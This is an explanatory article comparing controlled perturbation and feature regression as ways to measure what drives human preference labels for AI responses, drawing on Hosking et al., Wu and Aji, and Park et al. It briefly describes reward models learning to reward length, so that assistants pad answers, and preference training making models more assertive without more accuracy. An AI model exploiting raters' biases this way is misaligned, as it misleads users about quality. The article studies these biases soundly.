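# Measuring what drives human preference labels: controlled perturbation and feature regression compared

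## What is a driver of a preference label, and how can it be measured?

A preference label records which of two or more AI responses a person preferred, or how the person rated each one. Developers train AI assistants on large numbers of these labels, so whatever influences the raters can also shape the assistants. Raters can explain their choices, but their explanations do not always match what influenced them. Researchers therefore use two indirect methods. One changes a single property of a response and checks whether choices shift. The other fits a statistical model to existing responses and estimates how much each recorded property matters.

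### How people leave labels, and what becomes of them

In the simplest arrangement, a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Each row of the resulting dataset holds the prompt, the two responses and a 1 or a 0 for the choice. Other projects ask for ratings. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, participants first completed a survey about how much various qualities of an AI response mattered to them, then held up to seven conversations with language models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*.

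The main use of preference labels is to train a reward model, which is a model that scores responses in place of a human. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the standard recipe. It assumes that a person privately assigns each response a score r, and that the chance of choosing response A over response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

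P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point gap raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point gap raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score well. Public leaderboards also use preference labels to rank assistants by how often people choose their answers over competitors' answers.

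Both uses carry over whatever the raters responded to, whether or not it was wanted. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that a reward model fitted to such data can learn to reward properties that merely accompany the preferred responses. If people pick long answers because long answers tend to be thorough, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and an assistant trained on its scores may learn to pad its answers.

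### Why raters' own reasons are not enough

The obvious way to find out what moves raters is to ask them. PRISM's participants put helpfulness and factual accuracy at the top of their priorities, with average importance ratings of about 90 and 89 out of 100. The survey had no question about length or formatting. Yet Chen and colleagues found that length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as their text proxies for the surveyed qualities. (A text proxy is a quantity computed from the text that stands in for a quality it only approximates, such as a count of numbers and names for informativeness.)

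This does not show that the participants misjudged themselves. A crude proxy for informativeness will look unimportant even if informativeness is all a reader cares about, and participants who prioritised a quality did favour responses from models that other people perceived as strong on it. Better evidence on self-report comes from older experiments in which psychologists controlled the cause of people's behaviour, and so knew whether their explanations of it were correct.

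In one study described in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was of the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about position directly, virtually all denied that it could have mattered.

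People also make the opposite mistake of naming causes that had no effect. Students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. For some of them, the scene included a passage describing a baby's filthy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who read it believed it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons judge which causes would be plausible rather than remembering how they decided. Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea with a job applicant's file, varying five details such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers judged the applicant and then reported how much each detail had swayed them. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the details' true effects for judgments of her intelligence, but −0.31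 for how much they liked her. People who had never seen the file and only guessed how such details would influence someone were about as accurate about intelligence and as inaccurate about liking. Readers' reports seem to have been accurate where common sense happened to be right.

These studies have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and a shopper may deny that position mattered to avoid looking foolish. In *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, John and Edwards (1978) objected more broadly that influential papers, including Nisbett and Wilson's, kept repeating a pessimistic view that newer research had not supported. John and Edwards taught 17 people to price diamonds from four attributes, giving the true price after each of 100 guesses, and then asked how much each attribute counted. Prices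 computed from the stated weights closely matched prices computed from the true ones.

That result mostly fits Nisbett and Wilson's account. They expected accurate reports where people have learned explicit rules about what should count and get regular feedback on how well they follow them, and the diamond pricers had just had 100 rounds of feedback. A person choosing between two AI responses gets no comparable feedback. Raters may well be right when they say a glaring factual error put them off, since such an error is noticeable and an obvious reason to reject a response. There is much less reason to trust their reports of whether bullet points or an extra paragraph influenced them.

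### Inferring a judge's weights from the judgments

Long before AI assistants existed, psychologists worked out what a person was responding to by collecting many of that person's judgments instead of asking. Egon Brunswik developed the framework for this, the lens model, for visual perception from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that a judge cannot directly observe the thing of interest, such as tomorrow's weather or a patient's illness, and must infer it from imperfect cues that are usually correlated with one another. Researchers can then measure how the cues relate to the truth and how they relate to the judgment. A reader of AI responses similarly cannot observe accuracy directly and must infer it from the text.

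In 1955, Kenneth Hammond extended the model from perception research to clinical judgment. His study, recounted in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018), used data his student Todd had collected. Ten clinicians estimated the IQ of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the measured IQs was 0.47. Hammond fitted an equation for each clinician that predicted their estimates as a weighted sum of four cues from the test. The weights showed that some clinicians relied on cues unrelated to IQ while others neglected useful ones. Equations fitted to half the patients predicted the clinicians' estimates for the other half with a median correlation of 0.85.

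Hammond's clinicians were judging something that had a correct answer. Often there is no correct answer, or nobody knows it, and the researcher can only describe how the judge weighs the cues. This version of the method is called policy capturing. It is the closer precursor of work on preference labels, because "which response do you prefer?" usually has no correct answer. The meta-analysis *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008) drew on 249 task environments from about five decades of lens model research.

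For *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968), a stockbroker named the 11 factors he needed to recommend a stock. Slovic then invented 128 companies, each with a high or low value on every factor, and had this broker and a colleague rate them all. The first broker had given an elaborate rationale for each factor, but only six had a significant effect of their own on his ratings, and some others mattered only in combination. When Slovic later asked both brokers to divide 100 points among the factors by importance, the first came very close to the weights Slovic had inferred, while his colleague was less accurate.

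In a 1971 review quoted by Nisbett and Wilson, Slovic and Lichtenstein found "serious discrepancies" between stated and inferred weights in every study that allowed the comparison. Nisbett and Wilson added that nearly all of those studies also showed some correspondence. Together, these findings suggest that people have partial insight into their own weights. This is a problem for anyone relying on stated reasons alone, because the reasons themselves don't show which ones are accurate.

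Hammond's and Slovic's studies differ in whether the cues were correlated, which matters a great deal for AI responses. Slovic made up his companies and kept the cues uncorrelated, so if ratings rose with a cue, that cue was responsible. Hammond used real patients, whose cues were correlated, so the weight a regression gave to one cue could partly reflect the clinician's use of another. This is possible even when the regression predicts the clinician's judgments well. Hammond later acknowledged that he had overemphasised regression as a model of how people combine information, even though the lens model did not require it.

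### What it means for a feature to move a label

A feature is any property of a response that someone can record, such as its word count or whether it contains an error. A feature is a driver if changing it alone changes the label. To find out whether a feature is a driver, one has to compare the labels the same person would give the same response with and without it, on the same occasion.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the usual statistical notation for this. Y(1) is the label a response would get with the feature, and Y(0) is the label it would get without it. The feature's effect on that one judgment is Y(1) − Y(0). This difference can't be observed directly, because the rater reads one version and gives one label. Showing the same rater the second version afterwards does not quite supply the missing label, because the rater has already read the first.

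Averages are within reach where single effects are not. The average effect is the mean change in preference if one feature were changed in every response and everything else were held fixed:

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the mean over all the judgments of interest. Suppose that 1,000 people each compare an answer with some rival, and that the answer would win 580 times in a longer version and 520 times in a shorter one. The average effect of the extra length is then 0.58 − 0.52, or six percentage points. The figure might come from 60 people whom length won over and nobody whom it put off, or from 100 of the former and 40 of the latter. It also belongs to a particular mix of people and prompts. Conciseness, to take an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, is worth more in a summary than in a piece of creative writing.

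Confounders bias most simple estimates of a feature's influence on the label. A confounder is something that is associated with the feature and also affects the label, so its influence is wrongly attributed to the feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts and laypeople using the same assistant. The experts ask narrower questions and get answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than laypeople would. Simply comparing the labels on technical and plain answers would attribute to jargon a difference that comes partly from who was reading.

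Randomisation deals with this by using chance to assign each rater a version. Experts and laypeople, and hard and easy prompts, are then split about equally between the two groups, and the balance improves as the sample grows. The difference between the groups' average labels is an estimate of E[Y(1) − Y(0)], even though no rater labelled both versions.

Regression can be used on data collected without controlling any features. It fits a formula that predicts an outcome from several features at once, and the number that multiplies each feature is its coefficient. For example, a formula might predict a rating of 50, plus 0.05 for every word, minus 12 for every error. The coefficient on length is 0.05, so if two answers have the same number of errors, the formula predicts a rating five points higher for the one with 100 more words. When the outcome is a choice, the formula usually predicts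 a probability through the same σ curve that reward models use. The comparison holds errors equal because they are in the formula, but it doesn't account for confounders that the formula omits. A coefficient therefore describes differences between existing responses and does not necessarily show what caused them.

### Two ways to ask whether length matters

Suppose an assistant's users choose the longer of two answers more often than the shorter one. Do they choose it because it is longer?

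Controlled perturbation means changing one chosen feature of a response and comparing how people judge the versions. To test length, a researcher would take a set of answers and write a longer version of each that adds words but, ideally, no information. The researcher would then randomly assign which version each rater sees next to the competing answer. If the longer versions win more often than the originals, by more than chance would explain, then something about the lengthening affected the raters' choices.

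Feature regression uses natural comparisons, which are pairs of responses from ordinary data collection that nobody edited for an experiment. The researcher records features of each response, such as its word count, measured by machine, or its number of errors, perhaps counted by hand. A regression then predicts the labels from all of these features together, and the coefficient on length estimates how much more often people choose a longer answer when the other recorded features are equal. One dataset can yield coefficients for dozens of features, whereas a perturbation study needs a new set of edits for each feature it tests. A researcher can use both methods, as Hosking and colleagues did in 2024.

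Regression and experiments can each give a wrong estimate of how much a feature, such as length, affects preference labels. Confounding is mostly a problem for regression. Longer answers may come from better models, and unless the regression controls for what makes those models better, it will overstate the effect of length. Random assignment protects an experiment from this problem, but the edits must change only the feature being tested. Someone who lengthens an answer may also make it friendlier or clearer, or add a fact, and the raters may be responding to any of these changes.

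Annotation quality matters whenever a person or a program has to record a feature. Factual errors are harder to spot than words are to count, and if annotators miss many of them, the coefficient on errors will be wrong and the coefficient on length may be wrong too. The results also may not hold for ordinary responses, a concern Brunswik raised with the experimental psychologists of his day. An answer padded for an experiment may not resemble anything an assistant would write, and raters swayed by artificial padding might not be swayed by the length they meet in normal use.

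## What does a study that uses both methods look like?

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used a feature regression to estimate which errors lower raters' scores, then a controlled perturbation to test how reliably raters spot errors. The results of the second experiment cast doubt on the data used in the first. The paper came out in September 2023 and was accepted at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Its language models all date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of today's assistants. Its findings about how people read are more likely to still hold.

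### Which errors lower a score

The prompts asked for summaries of news articles, product descriptions based on a specification, and answers to "how to" questions. The responses came from MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Command, a model made by Cohere, where Blunsom and Bartolo worked. The study also included the human-written text that came with each prompt, for 900 outputs in all.

Crowdworkers saw outputs in pairs, both for the same prompt. One group rated the overall quality of each output from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether each output contained each of ten kinds of error. Every output appeared four times, once with an output from each of the other sources. Its final quality score was the average of its four ratings, and its final label for each error was the most common verdict.

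The people who marked errors also gave an overall score at the end. For almost every error type, their scores correlated more strongly with the errors than the other group's scores did, apparently because looking for errors made people count them more heavily. The regression therefore used quality ratings from people who had never seen the list.

It predicted an output's score by starting from a constant and subtracting a weight for each error that crowdworkers had marked. The weights came from Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so assigns exactly zero to any feature that adds too little to the prediction. The table shows how often crowdworkers marked each error, averaged over the five sources, and the error's weight.

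| Error type | Meaning | Outputs marked | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | declines a reasonable request | 1.9% | 0.95 |
| Formatting | ignores the requested format or length | 2.6% | 0.76 |
| Relevance | goes off topic | 5.2% | 0.60 |
| Repetition | repeats itself | 2.8% | 0.53 |
| Factuality | states something false | 6.0% | 0.35 |
| Inconsistency | misrepresents information in the prompt | 5.7% | 0.21 |
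| Contradiction | contradicts itself | 1.6% | 0 |
| Fluency | has bad grammar or spelling | 1.1% | 0 |
| Scope | acts like a person or offers impossible actions | 0.7% | 0 |
| Harmfulness | is unsafe or offensive | 0.3% | 0 |

With the other marked errors equal, responses that refused scored almost a full point lower, and responses with a factual error scored about a third of a point lower. Hosking and colleagues concluded that preference scores under-represent factuality and inconsistency. The order is not surprising, since a refusal gives the reader nothing, while an article summary with one wrong date is still mostly usable. But regression can't determine how much a factual error should lower a score. Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, argues that the low weight is a concern because most applications, especially business ones, badly need accuracy.

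The study could not detect ordinary-sized effects of the four error types with zero weights, so the zeros are not evidence that raters ignore those errors. The authors attribute the zeros to rarity and say these errors appeared in less than 1% of outputs, though their appendix gives slightly higher figures for contradiction and fluency. Refusal was hardly more common than contradiction, yet it got a weight of 0.95, which rests on about 17 outputs. Rarity matters because the Lasso penalty shrinks the weights of rare errors more. In the usual version of Lasso, the authors' penalty setting of 0.01 lowers the weight of an error found in a share p of outputs by roughly 0.01 / (p(1 − p)), ignoring overlap between error types. For contradiction this is 0.65 points, so contradictions would get a weight of zero even if each one lowered an output's score by half a point. For harmfulness it is 3.6 points,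 on a scale that only runs from 1 to 5. The penalty also lowers the weight for refusal by about 0.54 but the weight for factuality by only 0.18, so the real gap between those two was probably wider than the table suggests.

Some of the other weights are also less certain than they look. Hosking and colleagues refitted the regression ten times, leaving out one error type each time, and described the changes as minor. Most were, but the weight on inconsistency rose from 0.21 to 0.48 when they left out relevance. Crowdworkers evidently tended to mark both errors on the same outputs, and the data are not enough to determine how much each one lowered the score. The regression also included only errors, not length. Raters preferred longer outputs, up to the length at which repetition became a problem, and refusals tend to be short, so some of the weight on refusal may be due to length.

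### Raters mixed up different errors

To check that raters were paying attention, the study included some pairs in which both outputs came from the same model but one answered a different prompt. Raters scored that output lower more than 97% of the time, so most of them were clearly paying attention.

The raters' error marks were less reassuring. Raters rightly marked responses to the wrong prompt as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and contradictions in these distractors. The prompt has no bearing on whether a response's statements are true or whether it contradicts itself, and the instructions told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. Marks for repetition, refusal and formatting stayed about the same.

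The authors suspect that people form a quick impression of a response and then find errors to match it. Marks for repetition and refusal did not rise, but those errors are easy to check at a glance, and a bad impression may affect only the judgments a rater is unsure about. Agreement between raters is consistent with this explanation. On Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement, raters scored 0.94 for refusal and 0.64 for factuality.

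This complicates the regression, which treats factual errors as a cause of low quality ratings. If a poor overall impression also leads people to mark factual errors, part of the 0.35 reflects that effect rather than the effect of errors on ratings.

### Changing the tone with hidden instructions

In the perturbation half of the study, the authors added an instruction before the prompt and hid it from raters. One instruction told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more asked for simple language, as if for a child, or for complex, technical language. A baseline condition had no added instruction. Outputs from Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat replaced the human-written texts, and the experiment covered 1,500 outputs. This method controls less than editing a finished response does, because the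 model writes a new response each time and anything about it may change.

Separate groups of crowdworkers again rated quality and marked errors, this time without the three rarest types from the table. A third group rated how assertive and how complex each output was, to check that the instructions had taken effect. Hosking and colleagues report these averages, all on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Instruction | Assertiveness | Complexity | Quality |
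|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.83 | 2.52 | 2.95 |
| None | 3.58 | 2.81 | 3.75 |
| Assertive | 3.73 | 2.93 | 3.84 |
| Simple | 3.12 | 2.15 | 3.25 |
| Complex | 3.77 | 3.30 | 3.86 |

Asking for caution lowered rated assertiveness by 0.75, while asking for assertiveness raised it by only 0.15, presumably because the models' responses were already assertive. Simple language was also rated less assertive, and asking for complex language raised assertiveness slightly more than asking for assertiveness did. Because assertiveness and complexity moved together, a difference in quality between two rows can't be attributed to either one alone.

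The cautious instruction also changed what the models did. Refusals rose from 3.5% of outputs with no instruction to 24% with it. Answers that weren't refusals could change too. When asked how to make sloe gin, Command 52B normally gave a recipe, but under the cautious instruction it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. A rater who preferred the recipe may have chosen it for its content and not cared about tone.

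### Crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive text

The instructions might have changed how many errors the outputs really contained, so the authors needed a standard to compare the crowdworkers with. They annotated 300 outputs for each error type themselves. Hosking later conceded that they are only human too, but pointed out that they had a stake in the study and took the time to check each output carefully. With refusals excluded, the appendix gives these rates:

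| Instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistencies: crowdworkers | Inconsistencies: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

As the text got more assertive, the authors found more factual errors and the crowdworkers marked fewer. If every crowdworker mark was correct, crowdworkers caught a little over half of the factual errors in cautious text, about a fifth in ordinary text and less than a tenth in assertive text. Anyone relying on their marks would have judged the assertive responses the most accurate of the three groups, although they were the least accurate by the authors' count. The authors say cautious responses had a lower true error rate because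 they tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Crowdworkers were asked to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs for errors, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. The authors' percentages correspond to only about 50 to 60 outputs per row. With samples that small, chance could easily explain why the gap between crowdworkers and authors was larger for assertive text (22 points) than for ordinary text (16 points). The difference between assertive text and cautious text, where the gap was about 5 points, is harder to dismiss. The authors also knew what they were testing for and could see the tone of each response, which may have biased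 their own judgments. Excluding refusals removed many more outputs from the cautious group than from the others, though the authors report much the same conclusions with refusals included.

Another difficulty is that raters found the responses in complex language as assertive as the ones written under the assertive instruction, yet the gap for factual errors was 14 points, smaller than for ordinary text. The small samples may explain this, or something else about the assertive responses, such as the kind of errors they contained, may have made their errors harder to spot.

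Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, ruled out that last possibility by inserting the errors themselves. They took AI explanations of moral judgments about pictured scenarios and introduced an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail into some of them. They then varied only the words that convey certainty, such as "might" or "definitely", and assigned the tone at random. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and reported whether it contained a factual or logical error. With hedged wording 50.4% reported one, with neutral wording 47.0%, and with confident wording 40.5%. After adjusting for the type of error, confident wording lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. The three percentages appear to include explanations with no inserted error, so part of the effect may be that confident wording makes people less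 willing to report any error, real or not.

### What missed errors do to the regression

The regression used the same kind of crowdworker marks, and the paper reports no expert marks for its 900 outputs. If factual errors were as common in those outputs as the authors found them to be in ordinary text, about 180 outputs contained errors, and crowdworkers marked about 54. The regression would then have treated well over a hundred outputs with factual errors as factually correct.

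It's hard to tell whether this makes the weight of 0.35 too large or too small. If the people rating quality noticed some of the unmarked errors and took points off, the supposedly correct outputs scored lower than they should have, and the weight is too small. But crowdworkers were more likely to mark errors in hesitant text, which got lower quality ratings anyway. Some of the weight may therefore be a penalty for hesitancy, which would make it too large. The spillover from bad first impressions would also make it too large. Correcting the weight would require reliable error marks for at least some of the outputs.

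The broader conclusion about factuality is more reliable than the number. Nobody asked the quality raters to look for errors, so they probably noticed even fewer than the people who were looking, and a label cannot reflect an error the rater didn't notice. The weight for refusal is also more reliable, because refusals are easy to see and raters almost always agreed on them.

### Whether raters like assertiveness

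Across the 1,500 outputs, rated quality correlated with rated assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. The authors say the direction of cause is difficult to determine. Raters may like assertive responses, or they may perceive good responses as assertive. The second reading is quite plausible because the question asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a better answer is usually more persuasive. Refusals are also likely to get low ratings for both quality and assertiveness, which would produce a correlation even if neither influenced the other.

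The hidden instructions give somewhat stronger evidence, because the authors chose the instruction for each response. The cautious instruction lowered average quality by 0.80, and the assertive one raised it by 0.09. The instructions caused those differences, but they changed more than tone. These averages seem to include refusals, and the additional refusals would account for about 0.2 of the 0.80 at the regression's weight of 0.95. The rest could come from tone, shorter responses or less useful content, such as the recipe for the wrong gin. Park and colleagues, who changed only the wording, found no detectable effect of tone on how much people agreed with the AI's verdict or trusted it. That result is a reason to doubt that tone explains most of the drop, although agreeing with a moral verdict is not the same as rating a response.

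Hosking and colleagues also asked whether training on preference labels makes models more assertive. At the same rated quality, Llama 2's responses seemed more assertive than the other models', and Command 52B's seemed less assertive. Meta had trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning on a lot of human preference data, and the researchers offer the comparison as preliminary evidence that such training may raise assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is thin because Llama 2 and Command come from different companies and differ in size and training data, and Llama 2 also ran with its own standing instruction to be helpful, respectful and honest. The researchers suggest repeating the comparison with models that start from equivalent base models.

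## How does a controlled perturbation study work, and what has it shown about human raters?

Hosking and colleagues' hidden instructions changed tone, length and content together, while most controlled perturbation studies try to hold more of the response fixed.

### From a feature to a win rate

Suppose a researcher suspects that raters choose an answer less often when it hedges. The researcher first needs a definition of hedging that two people would apply in the same way. "Opens with the words 'I think'" would work, but "sounds unsure" is too vague. The researcher then takes a sample of ordinary answers and makes a second version of each that adds only the hedge.

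The next step is to check the edits, because some of them fail. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, asked GPT-4 for answers containing mistakes, but some contained none, so they reviewed every answer and corrected the failures by hand. Park and colleagues had two people inspect the errors they had put into AI explanations. The inspectors confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases and found an unintended second error in 3.3%. A failed edit pulls the measured effect towards zero because the rater sees two versions that don't differ in the feature, while an unintended change can shift the measured effect in either direction.

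The study should then randomize what each rater sees. In a side-by-side design, each rater sees the original and the edited version together, in random order. Wu and Aji's expert raters tended to favour whichever answer came second, and Wu and Aji dealt with this by collecting judgments on every pair in both orders. In a separate-groups design, each rater sees only one of the versions, chosen at random, next to a rival answer.

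Showing each version of an answer to a separate group of raters makes it easier to hide the study's purpose. A rater who sees the same answer twice, once with "I think" and once without, can guess what the study is about and may choose what seems like the sensible response. Haverals and Martin (2026) used separate groups for this reason in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, a study of how author labels affect judgments. The people who saw no labels also saw no mention of AI in the task.

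The final step is to estimate the win rate, the share of comparisons a version wins, usually with a tie counting as half a win. If raters compare the two versions side by side, a 50% win rate means they had no overall preference. If separate groups each compare one version with the rival, the effect is the difference between the two versions' win rates.

The two designs can give quite different numbers for the same driver. Suppose the hedge lowers an answer's score by 0.2 in the standard model of preference labels. Compared side by side with the original, the hedged version would win σ(−0.2), or 45% of the time, five percentage points below an even split. If the original beats a weaker answer 88% of the time, a score gap of 2, the hedged version would still beat that answer σ(1.8), or 86% of the time, a loss of only two percentage points. Raters choosing between near-identical answers have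 little besides the hedge to judge by, so a side-by-side result can overstate how often hedging decides an ordinary comparison.

### Ways of making the versions

A perturbation study has the tightest control when it changes only the information shown with a text, such as the author's name. If two groups read the same text under different authors' names, nothing in the text can explain a difference between their choices. But most features of interest are part of the response itself, so this method can't test them.

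A fixed template adds the same words to every response. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) showed people only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's...", so that the answer itself could not affect them. Templates are easy to reproduce, but they can sound mechanical, and a result for "I think" may not hold for "probably".

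Manual insertion works well for factual errors. The editor falsifies one claim and leaves the rest unchanged, which gives good control. But the editor also chooses how obvious the error is, and that choice may largely determine the result. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) tested people and models on inserted errors, fake references and rich formatting. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) later applied the earlier paper's fake-reference method to model judges, using book citations, website references and quotations from famous people. Fake citations are useful edits because they make a claim look better supported without changing the claim itself.

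Language models can rewrite thousands of responses cheaply, for instance by putting the same information into more words. The rewrites usually read naturally, but they tend to differ from the originals in other ways too. Rewriting each response twice can reduce this problem. Changing the instructions used to generate the responses, as Hosking and colleagues did while hiding the instructions from raters, gives the least control. It may still be the only option for a broad quality such as analytical depth, which nobody can insert into a finished document.

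### How many judgments a study needs

Suppose the edited version would win 55% of side-by-side comparisons in the long run. A study needs enough judgments to tell this from 50%. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The required number of independent judgments is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780.

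The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square roots measure how much individual choices vary, and 0.05 is the effect we want to detect. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample, so telling 52.5% from 50% takes about 3,100 judgments.

Small studies can therefore detect only large effects. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100), or about 10 points either way, so an observed win rate of 55% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 45% to 65%. Detecting a difference between win rates of 50% and 55% in two separate groups takes about 1,560 judgments per group, four times as many in total as the side-by-side test.

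These figures assume independent judgments, but those by the same person usually aren't. A rater who dislikes hedges will repeatedly vote against them. If each rater judges m pairs and those judgments have a correlation of ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgments. With ten judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the 780 becomes almost 1,500. Reusing a handful of prompts causes the same problem, since all the judgments about one prompt share its peculiarities.

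### Factual errors against short or clumsy answers

Wu and Aji tested how raters weigh false content against poor presentation. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write six kinds of answer to each: correct, with one minor factual error, with several minor factual errors, with several major factual errors, with spelling mistakes, and with bad grammar. Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major errors included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Each kind of answer came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

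In all, 377 American crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons, and 20 "experts" made 200. The experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they could read English well but didn't necessarily know the subjects of the questions. Raters could declare a tie, and crowdworkers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice.

Wu and Aji summarised the results as Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A gap of d rating points implies that the higher-rated answer should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons, which is the same curve that reward models use on a different scale. Converting the ratings gives the share of comparisons that a correct 100-word answer should win against each of the others:

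| Rival answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |
| Bad grammar | 61% | 58% |
| Correct but half as long | 67% | 68% |

Halving an answer's length lowered crowdworkers' ratings more than any kind of error did. Their ratings imply that they would choose a 100-word answer with several major errors over a correct 50-word answer 58% of the time. Experts would choose the correct short answer 69% of the time.

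Wu and Aji also say that raters favoured answers with factual errors over answers with bad grammar, but the evidence for this is weak. The crowdworkers' ratings for major factual errors and bad grammar are only ten points apart, which implies that one type of answer would be preferred to the other just 51% of the time. Experts clearly preferred bad grammar to major errors. The expert figures are rough, since some types of answer appeared in only 28 comparisons, but the gap between major errors and bad grammar is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance.

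The crowdworkers' percentages are all fairly close to 50%, and careless rating may be one reason. Their agreement with experts was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random choices move every percentage closer to 50%, so attentive crowdworkers might have penalised all the flaws more.

A follow-up suggests that the crowdworkers missed the factual errors rather than noticing and forgiving them. When Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers to judge accuracy separately, they rated short answers with several major errors almost the same (955) as correct short answers (963). Hosking and colleagues similarly found that crowdworkers missed most factual errors even when looking for them.

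Some kinds of error are also easier to notice than others. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, 69% of participants reported an error when the explanation contradicted itself and 66% did when it included an invented detail, but only 39% did when it left out a necessary step. When no error had been inserted, 16% reported one. Participants also agreed less with the AI's verdict when the explanation contained one of the two kinds of error they reported more often. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 4.21 for sound explanations, 4.00 for those with an omission, 3.52 for contradictions and 3.38 for invented details.

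Participants who missed an inserted error agreed with the verdict almost as much as those who read a sound explanation (4.08), while those who reported an error agreed much less (3.30). The researchers controlled which explanations had errors but not who noticed them, and people who disagreed with a verdict may have looked harder for faults. The comparison therefore can't establish that errors matter only when people spot them.

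### The same text under another author's name

Haverals and Martin tested whether a text's supposed author affects how people judge it. Their human-written passages came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version for 30 of the styles, and participants chose which passage in each pair fitted the style better. Each of the 556 participants judged five pairs and was randomly assigned to see no author labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

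People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when it was labeled as Queneau's. The texts were the same each time, so the labels must have caused the 13.7-point difference between the last two groups. The reported margins of error are about three points either way. They appear to be calculated as if each person's five choices were independent, so the real margins are probably a little wider, but still far too small to explain the difference.

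The 13.7 points measure the effect of exchanging two labels, since each swap credited one passage to a human and the other to an AI. Adding a single "AI-generated" label to one response would presumably shift fewer choices. The human label also named a celebrated author and his translator, so some of the effect may come from Queneau's reputation. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with plainer labels and got similar results, but only with model judges.

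People may rely on the label less when they can check the text. One exercise forbids the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose that version when the labels were correct, and six of 33 chose it when the labels credited it to Queneau. This is the opposite of the general pattern, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

A similar experiment used answers to everyday questions on topics from politics to programming. According to *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?*, a summary from the Russian university HSE, people tended to prefer AI answers when they didn't know who had written them, and their preferences shifted once they knew. Anyone collecting preference labels can remove this effect by hiding the source of each response.

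### Longer answers, with and without more content

Wu and Aji's short answers also contained less information, so raters may have been reacting to the missing information. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *JudgmentBench*, a study of lawyers, and then tried to resolve it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview. They instructed it to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision and depth of analysis. Fifty-one lawyers then made 1,530 pairwise choices and picked the version with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time.

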